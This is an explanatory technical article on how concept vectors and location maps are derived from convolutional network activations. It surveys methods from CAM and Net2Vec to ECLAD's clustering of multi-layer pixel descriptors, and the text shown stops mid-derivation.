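# Locating learned visual concepts in the activations of convolutional networks

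## What it means to detect a concept and to locate it

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a machine-learning model that processes an image by passing small learned filters over it. Engineers train CNNs to sort pictures into classes, such as breeds of dog, grades of eye disease, or intact and faulty machine parts. During training, a network also learns to distinguish patterns that the labels don't name, such as fur, a wheel or a scratch on metal. Researchers call these patterns concepts and have built many methods for finding them inside trained networks. A good number of these methods can detect that a picture contains a concept, but a method that does this well can still fail to locate the concept within the picture.

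### From an image to activation maps

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, 150,528 in all. Each layer of the network computes a new grid from the previous layer's grid. A convolutional layer does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three positions high and three wide. At each spot on the grid, the layer multiplies each of a filter's weights by the number at the matching position, adds up the products, and usually sets the sum to zero if it is negative. The results of one filter at all the spots form a channel, and the layer's channels stacked together form its activation map, which has a height, a width and a number of channels. Because the same filter is applied at every spot, high numbers anywhere in a channel represent the same kind of match, which makes location maps possible.

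ResNet-18 is a convenient example. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as the shallowest of five networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's opening layers shrink the image to a 56 by 56 grid. Four stages follow, each a group of convolutional layers that share a grid size.

| Stage | Grid positions | Channels | Numbers in the activation map | Pixels from one grid position to the next |
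|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 | 4 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 100,352 | 8 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 50,176 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 25,088 | 32 |

Whenever the grid halves, the number of channels doubles, a rule that He and colleagues adopted to keep the computing time per layer constant. After the last stage, the network averages each of the 512 channels over its 49 positions and computes the class scores from these averages.

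Position becomes less precise as the network gets deeper. One position in the last grid stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and a pinhole ten pixels across fills about a tenth of such a block. (The pixels that can affect the position, its receptive field, spread well beyond the block.) Deeper layers also represent more complex patterns. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of successive layers. The classifiers recognised colours well at every depth, but their accuracy on objects and people rose in the deeper layers. Locating a complex concept therefore starts from the coarsest grids.

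### Concepts and the vectors that stand for them

Researchers use two definitions of "concept". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, defines a concept as something that people can describe in words and could attach as a label to an image or a patch of one. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022), which introduces a method that finds concepts by clustering descriptions of single pixels, defines a concept as a pattern that the model has learned to differentiate. The second definition is safer for locating concepts, because a network does not necessarily use the same categories as people. When Posada-Moreno and colleagues analysed a network trained to inspect metal castings, pinholes, scratches and deformed edges all fell under one concept, which the researchers chose to call "defect".

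A concept vector represents a concept inside the network as a direction or point in the space of a layer's activations. The simplest choice is a single channel, as in Network Dissection (2017), where Bau and colleagues looked for the channel that best matched each named concept. Net2Vec instead gives every channel in the layer a weight, and the list of weights is the vector. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) includes an intermediate, sparse variant among its baselines, in which at most 16 channels have nonzero weights. Other methods use the centre of a cluster of activations as the vector.

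The last stage of ResNet-18 has 512 channels, too few to give each of the 1,197 concepts in BRODEN, the annotated image collection that Bau and colleagues assembled, its own channel. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared single channels with learned combinations of channels in AlexNet, an older CNN with five convolutional layers. In the last convolutional layer, a combination did at least as well as the best single channel at detecting the concept for 88.1 per cent of concepts, and at marking its region for 75.7 per cent. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or very small objects, where the combination's larger number of weights made learning unreliable. A single channel can also respond to several concepts, as one in AlexNet did to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

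### Three ways to feed a detector

How a concept vector is applied to activations determines whether it can locate the concept. The symbol $A_{ijk}$ denotes the activation in row $i$, column $j$ and channel $k$ of a map with $H$ rows, $W$ columns and $K$ channels.

One option is to flatten the map into a single long list and give each entry its own weight:

$$s = b + \sum_{i,j,k} w_{ijk}\,A_{ijk}$$

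In the method Kim and colleagues describe, an analyst collects pictures that show the concept (striped things, say) and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For the last stage of ResNet-18, it has 25,088 entries. The result is an image-level detector, which gives each image one score $s$ and uses a cut-off to label the concept present or absent. Because each position has its own weights, a detector trained on pictures with stripes in the middle may have learned little about stripes in a corner.

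Another option is to average each channel over the grid first:

$$s = b + \sum_{k} w_k \left( \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} A_{ijk} \right)$$

Averaging each channel over the 49 grid positions reduces the number of weights needed to 512, and Schwalbe notes that some researchers average for this reason, to save memory. The result is still one score per image, but the score no longer depends on position. A channel with the value 49 at one position and zero at the other 48 has the same average as a channel with the value 1 everywhere, and shuffling the 49 positions would not change the score. ResNet-18's class prediction has the same property, because the network's last step works from such averages.

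The remaining option is to apply the weights to one position at a time:

$$m_{ij} = b + \sum_{k} w_k\,A_{ijk}$$

This yields 49 scores instead of one, in the same 7 by 7 grid, which is called a concept map. Enlarging the map to the size of the image and then reducing each pixel to yes or no gives a concept mask. Schwalbe also describes a compromise in which the detector reads a small window of neighbouring positions, so that each score reflects some of the surrounding context.

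Fong and Vedaldi found evidence that the choice of input affects what a detector learns, and that a good wheel detector may not recognise wheels at every scale. They trained an averaged detector and a position-by-position detector for the same concepts on the same layer, then used cosine similarity to find which other concepts had the most similar vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The nearest neighbours of the position-by-position vector for "wheel" were bicycle (0.86) and motorbike (0.66), while those of the averaged vector were headlight (0.66) and car (0.53). For "dog", the neighbours were cat and horse for the position-by-position vector, and muzzle and paw for the averaged one.

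One plausible explanation is that a detector trained only to judge whole images can use anything that tends to appear with the concept. Pictures with headlights usually contain wheels, so responding to headlights helps a detector identify images with wheels. A map made from that detector's vector could then mark the headlights, and its accuracy on images would not reveal the error. The comparison does not settle this, because the two detectors also differed in other ways. The position-by-position detector used activations reduced to on or off, and it learned from outlines drawn around the object, which the averaged detector never had. But the use of outlines is much of what distinguishes training to locate a concept from training to detect its presence.

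### A casting with dark edges and a shiny patch

Posada-Moreno and colleagues use an example from quality control to show what can go wrong when detectors don't locate the concept they find. A factory photographs cast metal parts, and a CNN sorts them into good and defective. Defective parts have pinholes, scratches or deformed edges. The network wrongly classifies one part, which has somewhat dark edges and a shiny patch elsewhere, as defective. The shiny patch caused the error, but an engineer who runs image-level detectors learns only that the concept "defect" is present. She sees the dark edge in the photograph and concludes that the network has a problem with edges. If she then collects more training pictures with dark edges, she won't be addressing the cause of the error.

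The case is hypothetical, and the paper does not report a measured instance of it. What the researchers did measure makes the engineer's mistake look quite natural, though. They trained a DenseNet-121, a CNN of a different design, on real casting photographs, extracted ten concepts with ECLAD and gave each an importance score, a number for how much the prediction depends on it. The concept covering the defects scored 1.0, the highest possible. Next came the well-formed inner edges of good parts, at 0.49, and the background scored zero. Edges mattered to that network. Somebody who blamed the edge would be choosing a real influence on the network's decisions, just not the one at work in this picture. (The researchers judged by eye what each concept showed, so the labels "defect" and "edge" rest on their inspection.)

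An attribution map, which does not use concepts, rates how much each pixel contributed to the class score. Such a map could draw the engineer's eye to the patch, but she could not tell from it whether the network had taken the patch for a scratch, an edge or something else. People also read these maps poorly. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and used accuracy on caption-free pictures to establish whether a network was relying on the image or the caption. They then showed attribution maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the image and the caption had each been to the network. The workers answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two kinds of map, both from 2017, so the result may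 not hold for every attribution method, but it suggests that highlighting pixels is a weak way of showing someone what a network was responding to.

### What "the concept is here" can mean

Suppose the engineer gets a concept map, and the score for "defect" is high over the shiny patch. The claim "the defect is here" can then mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

A mask can be read as a claim about the object, for example that these pixels show a defect. In the example, that claim is false because the part has no defect. Testing the claim means comparing the mask with a source of truth outside the network, normally outlines drawn by people. Such outlines are scarcer than labels for whole images. Of the 1,189 BRODEN concepts that Fong and Vedaldi used, only 682 had outlines, and scenes and textures had none. For a concept like "street", the right outline isn't even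 obvious.

A map can be read as a claim that the concept vector gives a high score at a certain grid position. In the example that is true, and it is what the engineer needs to know. A map that correctly shows the network's response can therefore be wrong about where the object is, and marking it down for that would hide the fault she is looking for. Computing the score requires no outlines, but whether the vector stands for anything has to be tested. Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of pictures will produce a concept vector. They therefore retrained the vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose measured effect on the class stayed consistent. Maps can be tested in a similar way, by retraining the vector and checking whether the same positions score high. Even a stable response can appear beside the thing that people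 would outline because, as Posada-Moreno and colleagues observe, activations tied to a feature can drift off-centre or spread out as they pass through the layers.

Locating a concept can also mean claiming that particular pixels caused the response. A high score over a patch does not establish this, because each position in a deep grid takes in pixels from a wide area, and the response may come from something else in that area, such as a dark edge. One can test the claim by painting over the patch, running the network again and seeing whether the score drops, then doing the same with the edge. Attribution methods try to estimate the result without testing every change, and they can be applied to outputs other than class scores. Lucieri and colleagues (2020) applied them to an image-level concept detector, to find the region of a concept from a score that only indicates whether it is present.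 Schwalbe rates the results as mediocre, both on generated images and on photographs of celebrity faces. How much this counts against the attribution depends on whether the aim was to outline the concept or to find what caused the response. If a wheel detector responds to headlights, an accurate account of its causes will mark the headlights and score badly against an outline of the wheel.

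## Turning a concept detector into a map

A concept vector with one weight per channel can be turned into a map without further training. Most mapping methods build on a short piece of algebra that relates the score of a whole image to the scores of its positions. They differ in where the weights come from, which largely determines how far one can trust the positions.

### The image score is an average over positions

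A linear detector that works on averaged channels takes the averages first and applies the weights afterwards. Applying the weights at each position first and averaging last gives the same total:

$$s = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} \left( b + \sum_{k} w_k A_{ijk} \right) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

The expression in brackets is $m_{ij}$, the score of a single position. The image score is the mean of the concept map, so an analyst can obtain a map even from a detector trained to output only one score per image.

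A toy layer with two channels and four positions shows the arithmetic. The weights are 2 and −1, and the constant $b$ is zero.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Lower left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Applying the weights to the channel means gives 2 − 1 = 1, and so does averaging the four position scores. The upper-left position contributes more than the total, and the negative scores partly cancel it.

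If the upper-left and lower-right positions swap contents, the 6 moves to the opposite corner and the image score stays at 1. The score also stays at 1 if both channels are spread evenly, so that every position holds (1, 1) and the map is flat. Training with image labels compares only this score with the label. A strong response on the object, a strong response beside it and a weak response everywhere can all give the same score, so image labels alone do not determine the location.

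Varied training pictures help indirectly. A wheel detector that responds to headlights will fail on pictures of bicycles, and training will then adjust its weights to respond more to wheels. If wheels and headlights always appeared together, the detector could match the labels equally well by responding to either.

The identity holds only for a linear score and a true average. Taking the maximum of each channel instead gives (3, 2) and an image score of 4, which is neither the mean of the position scores nor the score of any one position. Some methods set negative position scores to zero to get a cleaner map. The scores then become 6, 0, 1 and 0, and their mean of 1.75 no longer equals the detector's score under average pooling.

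### Maps from image labels

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied the identity to the classes that a network already predicts. A network that averages its last activation map before classifying has one weight for every pair of channel and class. Applying the weights of one class at each position gives what they called a class activation map. (They summed over positions instead of averaging, which only multiplies the map by a constant, and they dropped $b$ because it hardly affected accuracy.)

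AlexNet and VGGnet, another widely used CNN, instead ended in fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every position. The researchers removed these layers, inserted an averaging step and retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. In most cases, such changes lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

To draw a box around an object, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and boxed the largest connected patch. In the toy example, only the position with the score of 6 would remain. The network had five guesses per picture, and a guess was correct only if both the class and the box were right. The researchers modified GoogLeNet, another CNN, to have a 14 by 14 grid, and this version failed on 43.0 per cent of the validation pictures. The original GoogLeNet classified better but failed on 49.3 per cent. Zhou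 and colleagues attribute its higher failure rate to its coarser grid of 7 by 7.

A version of GoogLeNet that took the maximum of each channel classified about as well as the averaging version, but its localization error was higher, at 45.3 per cent. The researchers argue that a strong response at one position is enough to produce a high maximum, whereas averaging encourages the network to respond over the whole object. On a separate set of test pictures, and with a refined rule for choosing boxes, the averaging version's error was 37.1 per cent, which is surprisingly low for a network trained only on image labels. A GoogLeNet trained with full supervision still did clearly better, at 26.7 per cent.

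The maps often covered less than the object. For a briard, a breed of dog, the map covered the head, and for a barbell it covered the plates. In one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. These regions distinguish one class from the other 999 and are not reliable outlines of the objects.

The same procedure works for labels outside the network's own classes. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the averaged channels for new image collections, including scenes and human actions, and used the classifiers' weights to draw maps. For the action "cutting trees", the map highlighted the chainsaw. They judged many of these maps by looking at examples rather than by measuring accuracy.

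### When every position has its own weights

Kim and colleagues' flattened concept vector, known as a concept activation vector or CAV, has a separate weight $w_{ijk}$ for each channel at each position. The score still splits into one contribution per position:

$$s = b + \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \sum_{k} w_{ijk} A_{ijk}$$

These contributions are hard to compare because a flattened vector can encode where the concept usually appeared in the training images as well as what it looked like.

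Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether this happens. They generated Elements, a collection of images that each contain four shapes of varying colour, texture and position. For concepts such as red or striped, they assembled three sets of images, with the concept anywhere, only on the left or only on the right, and trained vectors on each. They could not move the stripes in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges.

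For each vector, they then calculated how much weight it placed at every position:

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k} w_{ijk}^2}$$

This is called the spatial norm. Averaging the weights would be misleading, because large positive and negative weights at a position can cancel out in the average while still strongly affecting the score.

Vectors trained on pictures with the concept at the left had their largest norms roughly at the left, and norms close to zero in some other regions. When the concept could be anywhere in the picture, the norms were even across the grid only when averaged over many retrained vectors. For "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet, every individual vector had an uneven pattern, which changed with the random pictures used as counterexamples. A map made from a single flattened vector may therefore reflect which random pictures were used.

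A grid of spatial norms describes the concept vector and doesn't locate the concept in a particular image, even though it looks like a concept map. Uneven norms aren't always a fault. For example, some photographs of skin lesions have dark corners, so a vector for "dark corners" should depend on position.

Nicolson and colleagues also used the effect to study the network. They trained a network with the class "striped triangles on the left" and computed the TCAV score, the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. The vector for stripes on the left scored high. The vector for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors, which is consistent with the network having learned to use the stripes' position.

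Besides position, a concept's vector can reflect which other concepts it tends to occur with. In one version of Elements, colours and shapes combined freely, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In another, triangles were the only red shapes, and the similarity became slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, their vectors were almost as similar as vectors from two training runs for the same concept. A map for "red" made from such a vector would probably respond to a green triangle too. Vectors for colours that exclude each other pointed in partly opposite directions, so a green square might score lower on the map for "red" than an empty background.

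In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), De Santis and colleagues deal with the problem of position by averaging it away. They compute the mean activation map $\mu^{+}$ of the pictures that show the concept, subtract the mean activation map $\mu^{-}$ of random pictures, and average the difference over the grid:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} \left( \mu^{+}_{ijk} - \mu^{-}_{ijk} \right)$$

A channel gets a positive weight if it is more active, on average, in the concept pictures than in the random ones. Applying the weights at each position of a new image produces a map that does not depend on which class the network predicts. Using the same weights at every position removes the preference for left or right, but not the influence of whatever tends to accompany the concept. If most pictures of stripes show zebras on grass, channels that respond to grass will also get positive weights.

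*Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) uses attribution to trace an image-level concept detector's score back to the pixels. The later method CRAFT also does this with concept scores. Some of the paper's maps come from altering parts of the image and recording how the score changes. Others come from gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

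To test the maps, the researchers generated images annotated for ten concepts. With SE-ResNeXt-50, a large CNN, they report a recall above 80 per cent for most relevant concepts and an average above 60 per cent across all ten. Recall measures how much of the annotated region a map covers. A map that covers the entire picture has perfect recall, so these figures do not show how tightly the maps fit. Tracing the score back also cannot correct the detector, so if its weights favour the left side of the picture, the map will too.

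### Learning the weights from outlines

Outlines provide the location information that image labels leave out. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used them without training any weights, since each channel is already a map of one filter's responses. They enlarged each channel's map to the size of the image, applied a cut-off to turn it into a mask, and compared the mask with the outlines of many labelled concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. They then named the channel after the concept that matched best.

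Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well two masks agree by dividing the area they share by the area that either covers. The match describes the channel's behaviour over a whole collection of pictures, so a channel labelled "wheel" can still miss the wheel in a particular photograph.

Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec learns the weights from the outlines. It enlarges the grid of position scores to the image's size and converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until these values are high inside the outline and low outside it.

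If every pixel counted equally in training, a blank map would score well on small objects. When the outlines cover 5 per cent of the pixels, a blank map agrees with them on the other 95 per cent. The training objective therefore multiplies agreement inside the outlines by 0.95 and agreement outside by 0.05, which gives the two regions the same total weight.

Before the conversion to values between 0 and 1, the map is linear in the weights, so adding two concept vectors also adds their maps. Fong and Vedaldi found that the vector for "tree" lies close to the sum of the vectors for "wood" and "green". To the extent that this holds, the map for "tree" is the sum of the maps for "wood" and "green", so a lawn could raise the "tree" score because it is green.

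Using a single vector per concept also assumes that the network represents all examples of the concept in much the same way. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade instead fit a separate vector for every image. They start with all the weights at zero and adjust them for 50 rounds to reproduce the concept's outline in that image. The vector captures what separates the concept from its surroundings there, such as a particular cat from a particular sofa, and the researchers do not expect it to work on other images.

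Comparing many such vectors shows differences that a single vector trained on all the examples tends to blur. The vectors for "car" formed separate groups for cars that were near, at a middle distance and far away, and the average of one group can serve as a concept vector for new pictures. The researchers report that training a single vector on 50 to 100 pictures is enough to average out the smaller groups.

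The fits also give a rough idea of how well a weighted sum of one layer's channels can match an outline at best, because the weights were fitted to the same outline they were scored on. On 950 photographs of everyday scenes from the MS COCO collection, the mean IoU was between 0.63 and 0.69 for the tested layers of MobileNetV3 and between 0.55 and 0.67 for those of EfficientNet. (Two masks of equal size have an IoU of 0.67 when they share four fifths of their area.) These scores aren't a strict upper limit, since the fitting can stop short of the best weights. For one EfficientNet layer, it failed completely on 4.5 per cent of the pictures. Still, maps for unseen pictures should usually score lower than these fits.

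### Outlines from other models

Drawing outlines by hand is slow. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with two AI models. The language model GPT-4o proposes visible attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. GroundedSAM, a model that finds the image region matching a written description, then draws a mask for each attribute. An attribute is kept if it appears in at least 15 per cent of the class's pictures and its masks meet a minimum standard for covering the object. For ImageNet, this produced 3,602 concepts.

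For each concept, they collect 100 image segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts. They run the segments through the network while masking everything outside the segment at each layer, then subtract the mean activations of one group from those of the other. Averaging the difference over the grid gives one weight per channel, as in *Visual-TCAV*. The map is a weighted sum of channels, the form that the 2025 method CE-FAM also uses, followed by a normalisation:

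$$M'_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_{k} w_k A_{ijk}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \min\left(1, \frac{M'_{ij}}{n + \varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the highest score the weights produce on the average activation map of the concept's segments, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means the response is at least as strong as the peak score on that average map. If $n$ were 4, the toy map would become 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.

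Because the reference $n$ is fixed, maps can be compared between pictures, and the map of a picture without the concept can stay dark. Zhou and colleagues instead set their cut-off at 20 per cent of each map's own maximum, which marks a region in any picture with a positive score somewhere, even if the concept is absent.

Most of the published results concern a combined map for a whole class. To make it, Elisha and colleagues multiply each concept map by an attribution map, weight the product by how far the class probability falls when they blank out the concept's region, and add the weighted maps together. They compared the combined maps with human annotations of objects in ImageNet pictures. The mean IoU was 0.76 for ResNet-50, against 0.75 for the best competing attribution method, and the lead was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and 0.02 for ConvNeXt. Because the annotations cover whole objects,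 a map for "yellow beak" that fell on the bird's feet would score no worse in this test than one that fell on the beak.

FunnyBirds, a benchmark of generated birds with removable parts, comes closer to testing individual concepts. The researchers used the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as concepts, and checked whether the parts that the combined map rated as important were those whose removal lowered the class score most. ConEx scored 0.64, and the best competitor scored 0.61. The scale runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no relation, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28. Because the test measures only how important each part is, even a perfect score wouldn't show that the map for "beak" lies on the beak.

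The evidence for using segments instead of full pictures is better. Elisha and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between concept vectors and the activations of held-out segments. Across three CNNs, the similarity averaged 0.68 for vectors built from segments and 0.59 for vectors built from full pictures. This supports the idea that removing the background gives a purer vector. However, GroundedSAM also produced the held-out segments, so the comparison would not reveal a consistent mistake in its segmentation, such as including part of the head with every beak.

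### Concepts without names

Making a map for "yellow beak" requires a person or model to propose that concept first. Extraction methods instead search a network's activations for recurring patterns, which people can name afterwards. The best-known early example is ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019.

ACE first cuts pictures into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It enlarges each patch to the size of a full picture, fills the space around it with a uniform colour and runs it through the network. A clustering algorithm then groups patches with similar activations. As Schwalbe describes it, each cluster defines a concept, and the cluster's centre is the concept vector.

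Highlighting the patches that belong to a concept produces an image that resembles a location map, with borders drawn by a segmentation algorithm that uses only pixel colours. The network produces one set of activations per patch, which determines the cluster the whole patch belongs to. If a pinhole and the shadow next to it fall into the same patch, ACE cannot separate the network's response to one from its response to the other. The uniform filling also adds artificial edges around the patch, which affect the activations.

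People can also find ACE's concepts hard to recognise. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 participants pictures with one concept highlighted and asked them to pick the matching concept from five candidates, allowing up to three picks. Participants succeeded 72.1 per cent of the time with ConEx and 58.5 per cent with ACE. With up to three picks, random guessing could have succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time.

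ConceptShap (Yeh et al., 2020) works without superpixels. At each grid position, it takes the dot product of the activations with each of a set of concept vectors and sets small products to zero. It learns the vectors by requiring that a small additional network can reconstruct the activations from these products well enough for the classifier to keep its accuracy. Each product belongs to a grid position, so the products can be arranged as a map, but only at the resolution of the chosen layer.

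When Posada-Moreno and colleagues introduced ECLAD in 2022, they argued that earlier methods could detect concepts but not locate them. This is a fair description of Kim and colleagues' image-level detectors and of ACE, in which a separate algorithm sets the patch boundaries and the network evaluates each patch as a whole. It is unfair to ConceptShap, which does score positions.

Network Dissection and Net2Vec had produced masks from activations and compared them with outlines years before ECLAD, so the gap that ECLAD describes did not exist for concept analysis in general. Schwalbe notes that Net2Vec works on single grid positions in order to locate concepts. But both methods need outlines of a concept that has already been named. An engineer who does not yet know that a shiny patch is misleading her network has no reason to outline shiny patches, so the gap was real for her.

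## Describing each pixel by activations from several layers

Posada-Moreno and colleagues published ECLAD (Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors) in *Pattern Recognition* in 2023. They designed it for cases like the engineer's, where nobody has named the concept beforehand. The method describes each pixel by a long vector of activations, clusters the vectors from many pictures, and treats the centre of each cluster as a concept vector. To locate the concepts in a new picture, it assigns each pixel to the nearest centre.

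### Hypercolumns

Since deeper layers recognise more complex patterns but place them less precisely, ECLAD draws on several layers. Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014) had already combined layers for this reason in *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization*. They note that a filter in an early layer that responds to bars can locate a bar precisely but can't distinguish a horse's leg from a tree trunk. They therefore stacked the outputs of all the units above a given spot in the image, at several depths, into one vector, which they called a hypercolumn after a columnar structure in the brain's visual cortex. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so a few layers are enough in practice. One of their examples joins three layers of AlexNet into a vector of 4,736 values.

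Hariharan and colleagues wanted to outline objects rather than explain a network. They trained classifiers on hypercolumns, with outlines as labels, to decide which locations in a box belonged to the object. Using hypercolumns to refine the outlines in an existing system raised its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 100, from 49.7 to 52.8. The researchers also added a step that adjusts the boxes, so hypercolumns may not account for the whole gain. A redesigned system with a larger network reached 60.0.

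Seguí, Pujol and Vitrià (2015), in *Learning to count with deep object features*, used hypercolumns to find out what a network had learned. They trained a small CNN on pictures with up to five handwritten digits, using only the number of even digits as the label. Then they clustered the network's hypercolumns, counted how often each cluster occurred in pictures of even digits and in pictures of odd ones, and used a linear classifier to identify the clusters that indicated even digits. These clusters were located on the even digits in the pictures, and the same procedure located pedestrians for a network that counted people. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measure of accuracy.

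This procedure still needs one set of pictures with the concept and another without it, so somebody has to name the concept first. ECLAD clusters the vectors without such sets. The 2022 version of the ECLAD paper cites neither of these earlier works, although its pixel vectors are hypercolumns under a different name.

### Building the descriptors

For each network, Posada-Moreno and colleagues choose four layers spread across its depth. In ResNet-18, these are the outputs of the four stages, which form square grids with 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions on each side. Passing an image through the network once produces all four activation maps.

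The maps have to be the same size before ECLAD can join them, so it enlarges each one to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation. Most pixels lie between four grid positions. If a pixel lies a fraction $u$ of the way from column $j$ to column $j+1$, and a fraction $v$ of the way from row $i$ to row $i+1$, its value in channel $k$ is

$$(1-u)(1-v)\,A_{ijk} + u(1-v)\,A_{i,j+1,k} + (1-u)v\,A_{i+1,j,k} + uv\,A_{i+1,j+1,k}$$

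In the last stage of ResNet-18, grid positions are 32 pixels apart. A pixel on the line between two adjacent positions, 8 pixels from the nearer one, gets three quarters of the nearer position's value plus one quarter of the other's.

ECLAD then stacks the enlarged maps along the channel axis:

$$d_x = \left[\, f_U(f_{l_1}(x)) \;\cdots\; f_U(f_{l_n}(x)) \,\right]$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation map of layer $l$ for the picture $x$, and $f_U$ is the enlargement. The vector at row $a$ and column $b$ of this stack, $d_{x,(a,b)}$, is the pixel's local aggregated descriptor (LAD).

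For ResNet-18, a LAD has 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 960 values. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 LADs, or about 48 million values, which take up 193 MB at 32 bits each. Before interpolation, the four activation maps have only 376,320 values in total, which take up about 1.5 MB. Interpolation therefore increases memory use 128-fold without adding any information.

The deepest stage supplies 512 of the 960 values in every LAD, but it has only 49 distinct vectors. The other LAD values from this stage are blends of neighbouring vectors, and may not match anything the network computed at any position. For example, the descriptors change gradually between a grid position on a defect and one on plain metal. Some of the blends could be closest to the centre of a third, unrelated cluster, which would then appear in the masks as a thin rim around the defect.

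### Clustering millions of pixels

K-means is a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into a fixed number of clusters, which was ten in the ECLAD experiments. It starts with ten provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. This reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres:

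$$\sum_{x} \sum_{a,b} \min_j \lVert d_{x,(a,b)} - \gamma_j \rVert^2$$

The centre $\gamma_j$ has the same 960 dimensions as a LAD and serves as the vector for concept $j$.

Ordinary k-means goes through all the vectors in every round. Posada-Moreno and colleagues use up to 200 pictures per class, so a task with two classes can have 20 million LADs, which would take up 77 GB for ResNet-18. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, give memory as the reason for using minibatch k-means instead. This variant computes the LADs of a few pictures, adjusts the centres and moves on to the next few. When a vector $d$ goes to centre $j$, the usual adjustment is

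$$\gamma_j \leftarrow \gamma_j + \frac{1}{n_j}\,(d - \gamma_j)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of vectors that have gone to this centre so far, including $d$. Each centre is thus a running mean, which early vectors move a lot and later ones only slightly.

The ECLAD experiments used two pictures per batch, which gives 100,352 LADs, or 385 MB for ResNet-18. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same descriptor, so a batch is less varied than 100,352 independent descriptors would be. It makes sense to shuffle the pictures first so that the early batches don't all come from one class.

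Every pixel counts equally in the sum of squared distances, which puts small features at a disadvantage. A pinhole ten pixels across covers less than 0.2 per cent of the picture. Unless pinholes have very unusual descriptors, k-means can reduce the sum more by splitting a large, varied background into two clusters than by giving pinholes their own centre. This may partly explain why pinholes, scratches and deformed edges ended up in one concept in the casting example, though the network may also represent them alike.

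The layers don't influence the distance equally. The squared distance adds up the differences over all 960 channels, and the descriptor's formula does not rescale them. If every channel varied by about the same amount, the deepest stage would account for more than half of the distance and the first stage for 7 per cent. The real shares depend on how large each layer's activations are, which differs between networks. Anyone implementing the method should check these shares, because a mask that depends mostly on the 7 by 7 grid will have imprecise borders.

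### From cluster centres to masks

The mask of concept $j$ contains the pixels whose LADs are closer to $\gamma_j$ than to any other centre:

$$m^{j}_{x,(a,b)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \; j = \arg\min_q \lVert d_{x,(a,b)} - \gamma_q \rVert \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To show people what a concept looks like, ECLAD dims everything outside the mask:

$$(1-\lambda)\, m^{j}_{x} \odot x + \lambda x$$

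The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Pixels inside the mask keep their full brightness, and pixels outside keep a fraction $\lambda$ of it. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the surroundings stay faintly visible. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
describe(network, x, layers):
    maps = activation maps of the chosen layers for x    # one pass
    enlarge each map to the size of x                    # bilinear
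    return the maps stacked along the channel axis

extract(network, pictures, layers, n_concepts):
    for each batch of pictures:
        D = all pixel vectors of describe(x), for each x in the batch
        centres = minibatch_kmeans_update(centres, D, n_concepts)
    return centres            # the first batch also sets the starting centres

locate(network, x, layers, centres):
    d = describe(network, x, layers)
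    for each pixel (a, b):
        label[a, b] = index of the centre nearest to d[a, b]
    return one mask per concept: mask_j = (label == j)
```

Choosing the nearest centre turns out to be the same as comparing linear detectors. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

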